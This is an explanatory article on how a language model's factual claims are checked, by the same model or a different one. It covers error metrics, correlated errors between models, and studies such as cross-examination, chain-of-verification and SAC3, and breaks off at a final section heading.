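# Checking a Language Model's Claims: The Same Model or a Different One

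## How a model's claims are checked and how a check is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by predicting which words are likely to come next. The resulting text can contain false statements, which read as smoothly as the true ones. Researchers call these hallucinations or factual errors. Models now write far more than people have time to check, so developers and users often give the checking to a language model too, either the one that made the claim or a different one. Researchers have studied both arrangements for several years and disagree about how far to trust either.

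The generator is the model that made the claim, and the checker is the model that judges it. A check is a self-check if both are the same model, even if the checking happens in a fresh conversation or under a different prompt. Using a different model as the checker makes it a cross-check. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, published on the trade site ITPro in November, that UK business leaders now use one AI to fact-check another.

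### Five checks on one false claim

*SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers that 3691 is not a prime number because 7 and 13 divide it. Neither does, and 3691 is prime, so the model's claim is false even though the reason it gives sounds plausible.

The simplest check is to ask the generator whether it is sure. The question gives the model no new information, and the model either withdraws the claim or repeats it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used this check as a baseline for a more elaborate method. On a set of trivia questions, this check caught only 17.9% of ChatGPT's false claims.

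Asking again means putting the original question to the generator several more times and comparing the answers. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the answers can vary. The comparison is meant to separate facts the model has learned, which it should repeat, from guesses, which should change each time. Asked three more times whether 3691 is prime, the model says no each time, twice naming 7 and 13 as divisors and once 7 and 19. Because the answer stays the same, the check accepts the false claim. When Zhang and colleagues reworded the question, for instance by asking whether only 1 and 3691 divide 3691, the same model got it right. They also describe a case where the check would have counted against a correct answer. ChatGPT answered a question about US senators correctly, then gave several wrong answers when asked again.

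The idea of testing a claim with side questions comes from the courtroom. In the method of Cohen and colleagues, an examiner model reads the claim and writes questions about it, and the generator answers them. The examiner can then ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns, before it decides whether the claim is correct. If the claim is that 3691 is divisible by 7, the examiner could ask for the remainder. The answer is 2, which contradicts the claim, provided the model does the division correctly. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, the claim is that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The generator answered "Hymenaeus" when asked who the god of marriage is, and the examiner rejected the claim. Across their question sets, the method caught more than 70% of false claims. In the ChatGPT tests, the same model was both examiner and generator, so those tests are self-checks.

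A second model can read the question and the claim and give a verdict, either accepting or rejecting the claim. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a common wording, in which the prompt gives the question and a "possible answer", then offers the options True and False. The score is the probability that the model puts on True. Tan and colleagues had models judge their own answers this way, so the wording isn't specific to cross-checks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs the claim through a second model and measures how improbable each word is under that model, without asking whether the claim is true. In the paper's example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942 instead of 1941. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which flags the error. For 3691, a verdict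 check depends on whether the second model accepts a claim that comes with two plausible-looking divisors.

Alternatively, the second model can answer the original question without seeing the claim. Zhang and colleagues did this with 3691, and the second model answered that the number is prime. The two answers clash, so the claim is flagged. A clash suggests that at least one of the two models is wrong, as *Verify when Uncertain* (Xue, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) points out, but it doesn't show which, if either, is right.

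None of these five checks involves looking anything up. In *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between checks that rely on signals from the model itself and fact verification, which retrieves documents and compares the claim with them. They found that the two approaches catch different errors and that combining them worked best. The dispute over whether to use the same model or a different one is sharpest when no documents are retrieved, because the checker then has only its training to rely on.

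### Scoring a check

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of false claims that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Users usually want to know what share of the accepted claims is false, which neither rate measures directly.

In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false and 800 are true. A self-check accepts 120 of the false claims and 760 of the true ones. A cross-check accepts 70 of the false claims and 720 of the true ones.

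| Invented example | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | False share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 120 of 200 | 760 of 800 | 60% | 5% | 13.6% |
| Cross-check | 70 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 35% | 10% | 8.9% |

Without a check, 20% of the claims are false. The self-check passes 880 claims, of which 120 (13.6%) are false. The cross-check passes 790, of which 70 (8.9%) are false. The cross-check therefore keeps out more false claims, but it also rejects 80 true ones, compared with 40 for the self-check. Which check is better depends on how much harm a false claim does and what someone has to do when a true claim is rejected.

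The last column also depends on how often the generator makes false claims. If only 50 of the 1,000 claims were false and both checkers were unchanged, the share of passed claims that are false would fall to about 3.2% for the self-check and about 2.0% for the cross-check.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides most of this. In the invented example, the self-check is right on 84% of claims and the cross-check on 85%, which makes them look interchangeable. A "checker" that accepted every claim without reading it would be right on 80%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with current models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of those answers correctly, but accepting every answer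 would have scored about 80%. Choi and colleagues wanted to use checkers to estimate how accurate a generator is. By their calculation, relying on Claude Sonnet 5 to check GPT-5.5 would take about four times as many human-checked answers as having people check a random sample. Only 6 of the 56 pairings of generator and checker that they tried on this test reduced the number of human-checked answers needed.

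Many checks produce a score, such as the probability of True or the amount of disagreement among repeated answers, rather than a yes or no. Someone then has to choose a cut-off, and moving it trades false acceptances against false rejections. To compare scores without choosing a cut-off, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two false claims get doubt scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two true claims get 0.5 and 0.2. The false claim has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a false claim and a true one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

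AUROC measures only how well a checker ranks claims, so a checker with a good AUROC can still accept most false claims if someone sets the cut-off badly. A method's AUROC can also vary with the model and the questions. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had models audit their own answers. On a set of science questions, this gave large gains over one standard confidence measure for some models, but the signal was much less dependable on questions built around common misconceptions.

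### Three events that people confuse

Discussions of whether models "make the same mistakes" conflate three things that can happen when a second model looks at a false claim. The wartime question helps to separate them because it has many possible wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a number is prime, two wrong models must give the same wrong answer. Suppose the generator answers 1942.

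Both models may be wrong. A second model answering from scratch might say 1940, which is also wrong, but the two answers differ, so comparing them still raises a warning. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its method with a similar case, in which two models confidently give different wrong answers to a factual question. Any scheme that replaces the first model's answer with the second's fails in this case.

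Asking a second model the same question afresh doesn't reveal an error if both models give the same wrong answer, such as 1942. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis by Kim and colleagues of a leaderboard made up largely of multiple-choice tests. The analysis found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Comparing their answers would have helped in the other 40% or so.

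The single-model version of this event is the self-consistent error, a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked again. Tan and colleagues counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further answers all meant the same as the first. Asking again fails to catch such errors, almost by definition. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a score based on how much repeated answers varied had an AUROC of 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones, slightly worse than guessing. When the model was asked to judge its own answer, the AUROC fell less, from 0.76 to 0.63.

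Finally, the second model may accept the first's wrong answer, returning True when shown "1942". The verdict check then misses the error, and so do side questions if the examiner ends up accepting the claim. The second model may accept 1942 even if it would have answered 1941 on its own, because seeing a plausible answer can influence the verdict. A model that would have produced 1942 may also reject that answer when checking it.

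The rate at which a model accepts its own wrong answers can't be used as the rate at which it repeats the errors, even within a single study. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh conversation and without the reference answer, judged whether its answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. When they instead solved the question again without seeing the earlier answer, which removed one source of bias, they still made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

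### Detecting an error and correcting it

A check that flags "1942" is useful even if none of the models involved can supply the correct date, 1941, because the system can then withhold the claim, send it to a person, or look it up. Correcting the claim requires both detecting the error and finding the right answer. If one model answers 1942 and another answers 1940, their disagreement is enough to flag the error but doesn't provide the correct date.

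False rejections also do more harm when a model corrects the rejected claims. In the invented example, the cross-check rejects 80 true claims. If a person reviews these claims, this wastes some of their time. If a model rewrites them, it may make some of them false.

Most attempts at self-correction seem to fail because the model doesn't detect its errors. Song cites work by Kamoi and colleagues that traces the failures to this step, and Jin and colleagues found much the same when they had models revise their answers over five rounds, using the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of the answers that started out wrong, while between 66.9% and 96.0% of them ended up wrong but accepted. These results count against self-correction, but they don't show that the models lacked the right answers, since a verdict of "correct" gives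 a model little reason to look for a different answer.

### When two models accept the same false claim

Suppose two models each judge the same list of false claims. Shared false acceptance is the share of those claims that both accept, and it is the dangerous case, because neither model raises an objection. It depends on the two false acceptance rates, p₁ and p₂, and on the error correlation ρ, which measures how much more often the two models err on the same items than they would if their errors were independent:

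shared false acceptance = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to pairs of language models. The formula itself is ordinary statistics for yes-or-no events. The product p₁·p₂ is the overlap expected by chance alone, as when two coins both land heads. The other term is the extra overlap from correlated errors. It is zero if ρ is 0, and if ρ is negative, the models' errors overlap less than they would by chance.

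The square root converts the correlation, which has no units, into a share of claims. For an event with probability p, the variance is p(1−p). It is zero for a checker that accepts no false claims or all of them, and largest for one that accepts half. Statisticians define the correlation of two errors by subtracting p₁·p₂ from the rate at which both occur, then dividing the result by this square root. Rearranging that definition gives the formula.

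If two models have false acceptance rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both accept 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of the false claims. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 2.0 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, because two models can't share more errors than the more accurate one makes. The correlation at that maximum is only about 0.69, since it can't reach 1 unless the two rates are equal.

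Out of 1,000 false claims, then, both models could miss 5, 25 or 50, even if each model's own error rate stays the same. Testing each model separately can't show which number applies. By disagreeing, the other model exposes 90% of the better model's errors if their errors are independent, about half at a correlation of 0.3, and none at the maximum possible correlation.

Correlation between checkers' errors matters less, proportionally, when the checkers are poor. The invented self-check and cross-check from earlier accept 60% and 35% of false claims. If a claim must pass both, 42 of the 200 false claims get through when the errors are independent and about 56 when the correlation is 0.3, an increase of a third. At false acceptance rates of 10% and 5%, the same correlation made shared errors five times as common.

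The formula describes two models judging a fixed list. In an ordinary cross-check, the claims come from the generator, which has in a sense already accepted them, so the relevant rate is how often the checker accepts that generator's errors. As a rough approximation, the generator's false claims can be treated as the 10% of the list that it would accept. A checker with a 5% false acceptance rate on the whole list accepts 5% of those claims if the two models' errors are independent, about 25% if the correlation is 0.3, and half at the maximum possible correlation. A checker can therefore do far better on a general test set than on the one generator it has to check.

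## The case for letting a model check itself

Defenders of self-checks argue that a model can usefully check claims it has in a sense already accepted, because writing a claim and judging it are different tasks. They say a model can fail at the first while having the facts it needs for the second. Suppose a model writes that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The same model may have learned that Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 and that Congress declared war the next day. If the check includes a question about Pearl Harbor, the answer contradicts the claim and exposes the error without any new information. On this view, asking the model whether it is sure works badly because the question doesn't draw out any other facts the model has learned.

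### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People often recognise a name they couldn't have recalled, and language models show a similar gap. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models, two sizes from each of four families, on reworded versions of invented facts. One such fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Because the facts were invented, the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. Throughout training, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to say whether a proposed cure was right. The models learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly.

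This is probably because judging an answer is easier than writing one. To judge, the model only has to choose between two words. To write an answer, it has to choose each word from its whole vocabulary, and one wrong word can make the whole answer wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed the same gap on real facts. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed scores to it, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the correct score in 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of cases and only the wrong score in 0.20 × 0.12, or 2.4%. In the rest, it accepts both or neither. Asking the model to check both scores is therefore more useful than asking it for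 the score.

A self-check is a harder test than this, though, because the researchers made up the altered scores, whereas the false claims in a self-check are ones that the model itself gave a high enough probability to write. In Jin and colleagues' study, models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers about medical images. A self-check could also let an outdated claim through. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Letting GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models reason for longer made little difference to how well they produced or judged facts.

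### A model cross-examines itself

The courtroom method of Cohen and colleagues, from 2023, is an early attempt to check a model's claims against the model's answers about related facts. Its models are long out of date, but it shows clearly how much the design of a check can matter.

An examination has three stages: the examiner's first questions, any follow-ups, and a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". The generator answers the questions one at a time, with the claim still in its context. In 9% to 15% of examinations, the examiner gave some other verdict, which Cohen and colleagues counted as a rejection.

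A typical examination had six or seven questions. Many reworded the claim, but others broke it into parts or tested something that would follow from it. One claim was that Edmund is the second oldest of the four Pevensies in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories. The examiner asked for the children's birth order and ages, and then asked who was second on the list.

In two of the three settings, one model played both roles, with ChatGPT examining ChatGPT and the older GPT-3 examining GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues called this a cleaner setting because both roles "share the same knowledge". If the examiner catches an error there, the reason can't be that it has more knowledge than the generator. In the third setting, ChatGPT examined claims by LLaMA-7B, a much smaller model from Meta.

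They drew 1,000 questions from each of four collections. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions and Natural Questions of real users' queries, while LAMA and PopQA contain questions made from simple facts, such as where a place is. The best version of the method examined each claim three times and rejected it if at least two examinations found against it. On TriviaQA this caught 80.8% of ChatGPT's false claims, whereas asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 17.9%. Since both methods used only ChatGPT, the improvement came from the procedure, though it isn't clear from which part. Without follow-up questions, GPT-3's score on Natural Questions fell from 78.0 to 68.3, but a single examination with follow-ups scored only 68.5, so repeating the examination may have mattered as much as following up.

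These are F1 scores, which average (using the harmonic mean) the share of rejected claims that are false and the share of false claims that the examiner rejects. On PopQA, ChatGPT scored 85.4 when it examined its own claims and 82.5 when it examined LLaMA's. None of the simpler self-checks scored above 65.2 on ChatGPT's claims.

The self-check's F1 of 85.4 and the cross-check's 82.5 are not directly comparable, because the two tests used different generators, and LLaMA made far more false claims than ChatGPT did. This difference affects F1, because a checker that rejects every claim scores well when most claims are false. The table compares the method with that strategy. The scores for rejecting everything and the false rejection rates follow from the figures that Cohen and colleagues report.

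| Claims that ChatGPT examined | Share that are false | F1 | F1 from rejecting everything | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own, TriviaQA | 22.8% | 82.6 | 37.1 | 19% | 4% |
| Its own, PopQA | 54.4% | 85.4 | 70.5 | 16% | 15% |
| LLaMA's, PopQA | 75.1% | 82.5 | 85.8 | 23% | 31% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored higher than the examination did on LLaMA's claims. It would also have beaten the simpler self-checks on ChatGPT's PopQA claims, so the examination's 20-point lead over them is less impressive than it looks. The TriviaQA result is stronger evidence for the method.

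The error rates in the last two columns are worse for the cross-check too, but they can't show whether a different examiner helps, either. LLaMA answered the side questions about its own claims, so ChatGPT was working from a weaker model's answers. To isolate the examiner's effect, researchers would need to give both examiners the same claims, but Cohen and colleagues didn't have LLaMA examine itself or another model examine ChatGPT.

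### Hiding the first answer

A model that can see its earlier answer tends to repeat it, including the errors. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, therefore hid the answer from the model while it checked the facts. In their method, one model does every step without looking anything up. It writes a draft, then writes questions that would check the draft's facts. It answers these questions in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the draft, then revises the draft in light of the answers.

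Their main example is a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft included Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. In the example, the model is then asked separately where each was born, correctly answers Chicago and Boston, and leaves both out of the final list. Defenders of self-checks would predict this result. The model had the birthplaces but didn't use them when listing well-known New York politicians.

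Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method with Llama 65B on 56 requests of this kind. In the model's ordinary answers, 17% of the names were right. When the model wrote and answered the checking questions in one go, with the draft in view, the share rose to 29%. When it answered them without the draft, the share was 36%, or 32% if each question also had its own prompt. On a harder set of lists, the share was 12% for ordinary answers, 15% with the draft in view, and 21% without it, or 22% with separate prompts. The model was the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that hiding the draft helps.

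The improvement came from cutting names rather than finding better ones. With the draft hidden, the average number of wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and the average number of right names fell from 0.59 to 0.38. Nearly two thirds of the remaining names were still wrong.

A recent study found that the method had a much smaller effect. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, compared two self-checks on eight open models. In the first, the model reread its whole solution and gave a verdict. In the second, it wrote checking questions, answered them without the solution in view, and then judged the solution against those answers. Across all the models, the first check caught 55% of wrong answers and the second caught 59%. Both accepted 89% of right answers.

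The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Wrong answers caught, solution in view | Wrong answers caught, chain-of-verification | False rejection rate, solution in view | False rejection rate, chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 21% | 52% | 3% | 10% |
| Llama 3 3B | 77% | 54% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% | 85% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen had been accepting nearly every answer, and the new check made it much stricter. The small Llama model had been rejecting more than half of its right answers, and the new check made it more lenient. GPT-OSS, the largest of the eight models, was already good at spotting its errors and changed little. Samanta and colleagues tested mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning, where a checking question may need the same calculation that went wrong. The method may do better on plain facts such as birthplaces, but we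 can't tell from these results by how much.

### Training a model to check its own facts

All of these checks rely on prompting models that had no special training for the task. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead tried to train the model to check an answer before giving it.

The method starts with trivia questions that have known answers. The model answers a question, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a side question about that answer, for example by rewording the original or asking about something it implies. The model answers the side question without seeing its first answer, then tries the original question again with the side question and its answer in view. Gemma-3-27B judges whether the first and second attempts agree. The worked example ends with an answer if they agree and with the model declining to answer if they don't.

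Altinisik and colleagues kept only examples that paired agreement with a right first answer or disagreement with a wrong one. They trained the model on these examples but excluded the wrong answers from the text it learned to reproduce, because including them could have taught the model the errors it was supposed to catch.

They report that false answers fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, depending on the model, while recall, the share of answerable questions the model still answers, fell by between 0.4% and 5.7%. The tradeoff was much better for some models than others. Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers fell from 40.8% to 19.6% of trivia questions, while its right answers fell only from 58.5% to 55.5%. Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers fell from 14.8% to 9.7% and its right answers from 79.9% to 75.8%, so it lost almost as many right answers as wrong ones.

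The trained model checks itself without help, but its training relied on correct answers supplied by people and questions written by a larger model. Still, one experiment suggests that part of what the model learns is specific to itself. Gemma-2-9B declined to answer about 15% of the trivia questions after training on its own worked examples, but only 1.5% after training on examples from a Qwen model. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that each model family represents its uncertainty differently. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen examples mark the questions Qwen gets wrong, which aren't the ones Gemma gets wrong. Under either explanation, a model's own uncertainty provides information that another model's doesn't.

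### False facts that agree with one another

Self-checks of this kind catch a false claim only if the model's other answers are correct, or at least contradict the claim. If the model's false answers are all consistent with one another, it can pass any number of questions about them.

Cohen and colleagues found signs of this when they read 96 of their examinations. When the examiner accepted a false claim, the generator had also answered at least one side question wrong about 80% of the time, compared with about 14% when the original claim was true. One false claim was that an octahedron has eight vertices. Asked how many it has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each. The model's answers were consistent with each other because they describe a cube, so asking about edges wouldn't have exposed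 the mistake.

The 80% comes from a small sample, since at most 48 of the 96 examinations ended in a wrong verdict and some of those were rejections of true claims. Wrong side answers don't always let a false claim through. The generator also gave them for about half of the false claims that the examiner caught. If the wrong answers contradict the claim or each other, the examiner can still catch the false claim. In about a fifth of the false claims that got through, the generator made no mistakes on the side questions, so better questions or a better reading of the answers might have caught those.

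Another test points to the same problem. The models were asked to make up false answers and then check them. ChatGPT rejected 98.6% of its made-up answers to TriviaQA questions, compared with 80.8% of its sincere errors on the same dataset. A made-up answer is more likely than a sincere error to clash with what the model has learned. Self-consistent errors may often be supported by other falsehoods the model has learned.

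Better prompts can't do much about errors that a model makes consistently. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) criticises chain-of-verification for this reason, warning that without outside data it "may unknowingly validate incorrect responses", particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. The paper proposes combining the self-check with retrieved documents.

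### Letting the checker look things up

A model whose false beliefs about octahedra agree with each other can still find the error if it can consult a geometry textbook. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking with this kind of access. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each attempted a range of office and coding tasks, ten times per task. The same model then checked its ten results against the files that came with the task, without internet access or the correct answers. The study used the same model for both steps because developers who already use the best model available have no stronger one to check it with. A stronger checker would also have made it impossible to tell whether the method or the extra ability caused any gain.

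The paper gives four reasons why a model can check better than it generates. One of its examples, in which a model is asked for a company's revenue in the 2025 financial year, illustrates most of them. Two attempts give 100 million, from a draft report, and a third gives 120 million, from the final report. All three label the figure as dollars.

- Several attempts expose alternatives. A single attempt that used the draft had no reason to suspect that there was another figure.
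- The checker can concentrate on one claim, because the rest of the work is already done.
- It can look for evidence on that claim. The file history shows that the final report replaced the draft, and the source shows that the currency is euros. The generator could have opened the same files, but nothing had directed it to those details.
- It can use written advice about common mistakes, such as checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. People wrote some of this advice, and in other experiments the model wrote it after studying past failures.

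The full procedure, which also corrects the errors it finds, raised average scores across five sets of tasks by 6.2 points for Gemini (from 47.2) and 6.4 for Claude (from 49.6). Choosing the best of the ten attempts, without correcting it, gave a little over four of those points. A checker with the same files and tools, but without the written advice or the step-by-step procedure, achieved only about half of that four-point gain, so access to evidence helps, but the checker also needs guidance on how to use it.

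If neither checker can look anything up, a second model may be valuable because it has learned a fact that the first hasn't, such as that the United States entered the Second World War in 1941. If both can open the same history book, that advantage mostly disappears. The result still depends on which claims the checker flags as doubtful, whether it finds the right source and whether it reads the source correctly. Relying on outside sources is also a retreat from the original argument for self-checks, which was that the model already has the knowledge it needs.

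The hard part seems to be choosing what to doubt. On a set of banking, law and consulting tasks, 34% of the values that all ten of Claude's attempts agreed on were wrong. Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the checker had to look for evidence against the agreed values. This step never overturned a value that all ten attempts had right, but it also left shared errors uncorrected. In about 70% of those errors, the checker had confirmed a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came later in the work. A different model might have checked the later work, but the experiment didn't include one.

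## The case for a second model that knows different things

Self-checks have the most trouble with errors that a model makes consistently, which is one reason to use a second model. Xue and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, ten times who originally sang "Fool (If You Think It's Over)". It named Elkie Brooks nine times and Chris Rea once. The right answer is Rea, so taking the majority answer would have given the wrong singer. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral, named Rea all ten times.

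Supporters of cross-checks argue that a model that is confidently and repeatedly wrong gives no internal sign of the error. Asking again produces the same mistake, and side questions may only produce other mistakes that agree with it, as with the octahedron. They conclude that detecting the error takes a second model with different gaps. That model has to get right some of the facts that the first gets wrong, or at least get them wrong in a different way, but it doesn't have to be more accurate overall.

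### Errors that don't become rarer as models grow

Tan and colleagues count an answer as self-consistent only if 15 further answers match it. Llama's mistake about Elkie Brooks wouldn't meet that standard, because one answer in ten named Rea.

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model is therefore wrong less often, but asking again can't catch a larger share of its errors.

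Newer commercial models also repeat wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that students on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answered each question 50 times. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. In 77% of cases at least four fifths of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini but no more accurate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same level of agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of those.

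These figures probably overstate the problem for plain facts. The questions need reasoning as well as recall, a few may have wrong answer keys, and a model can consistently pick the same letter rather than the same answer. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions.

*OSCAR* (2026) gives a lower estimate for a small model, LLaDA-8B. It compared several parallel answers and found no variation in 15.5% of the model's hallucinations on trivia questions, 20% on questions that combine several facts, and 9% on a third dataset. Its definition differs from Tan and colleagues', so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most of a small model's errors do vary. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared whole models instead of single answers. Models that applied a concept more consistently in related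 contexts also tended to be more vulnerable to known mistakes, and the paper suggests outside evaluation instead of self-critique for such models.

### Reading a model's internal states

The usual way to score repeated answers is semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Ten answers with one meaning score zero. Its failure on Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors was typical. Across four generators and two sets of questions, Tan and colleagues measured an AUROC of between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The AUROC can fall below chance because right answers sometimes vary more than these wrong ones, so the method ranks some right answers as more doubtful.

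Self-consistent errors do leave some signal inside the generator. Tan and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right from a model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing text). Using only the generator's hidden states, the probe had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 on self-consistent errors, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. Comparing the generator's answers misses this signal, but it is weaker than the signal for errors that vary. Detecting it also requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

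Tan and colleagues then added a second model. It reads the question and the generator's answer without writing anything, and a separate probe reads its hidden states. A weighted average combines the two probes' scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × generator's probe + λ × checker's probe

The weight λ runs from 0, which makes the check a pure self-check, to 1, which makes it rely on the checker alone. Tan and colleagues chose λ by trying different values on a separate set of questions.

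They expected this to work because self-consistent errors seemed to be specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently gave the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made such an error. That figure leaves out questions on which Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer only some of the time or was wrong in a different way, so it doesn't measure the share of Qwen's errors that Llama would let through. Llama is also five times Qwen's size, so it may simply have known more of the answers.

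The second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in every test. AUROC rose by 0.01 to 0.08 when the probes' training questions came from the same set as the test questions, and by 0.05 to 0.10 when they came from the other set. The smallest gain was for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, where the checker was Qwen2.5-14B, a model from the same family.

Tan and colleagues tried four other checkers on that case. The generator's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

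| Checker for Qwen2.5-7B | Same family? | Checker's probe alone | Both probes combined | Weight on checker (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The most useful comparison is between the two small checkers, which did equally well alone. Llama added more to the generator's own probe, as one would expect if a different family brings different information, but the advantage was only about 0.01, on one generator and one set of questions. Moving from a small checker to a large one added more than three times that, even within the Qwen family, so these results support using a more accurate checker at least as much as using one from a different family.

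### Rephrasing the question and asking someone else

Methods that compare only written answers can use any model, including commercial ones. An early example is SAC3, the 2023 method behind the 3691 example. Zhang and colleagues tested it mainly on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. The method remains useful because it separates rewording the question from asking a different model, two changes that people often make together.

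The generator first writes ten rephrasings of the question, and a further prompt removes any that change its meaning. The generator and a second model each answer the rephrased questions, and the second model also answers the original. A language model then judges whether each new question-answer pair means the same as the original pair. It has to compare whole pairs because rewording a question can reverse the answer. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?" The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original.

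Zhang and colleagues hand-labelled 250 of GPT-3.5's answers for each of two question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The HotpotQA questions combine several facts.

| Answers compared with GPT-3.5's claim | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, same question again | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| GPT-3.5, rephrased questions | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.830 | 0.675 |
| Guanaco-33B | 0.880 | 0.727 |
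| GPT-3.5 (rephrased) and Guanaco-33B | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Self-checking with rephrased questions raised the score by about 0.07 on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions. Adding Guanaco's answers raised it by almost another 0.07 on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, Guanaco's answers were less useful than GPT-3.5's own answers to the rephrased questions, and combining the two brought no further gain. Zhang and colleagues point out that Guanaco was better than GPT-3.5 at the HotpotQA questions, while GPT-3.5 was competitive on Natural Questions.

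A second model can also fail by not answering. In another test, every claim was a false statement that some US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Asking GPT-3.5 the same question again caught 29.6% of the claims, and rephrasing the question caught 97.0%. Guanaco's answers caught only 45.6% and Falcon's 21.0%, because both models often declined to answer. Adding Guanaco to the rephrased self-check lowered its catch rate from 97.0% to 85.6%. Since all the claims were false, the test didn't measure how often these checks would reject a true one.

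### When to call the second model

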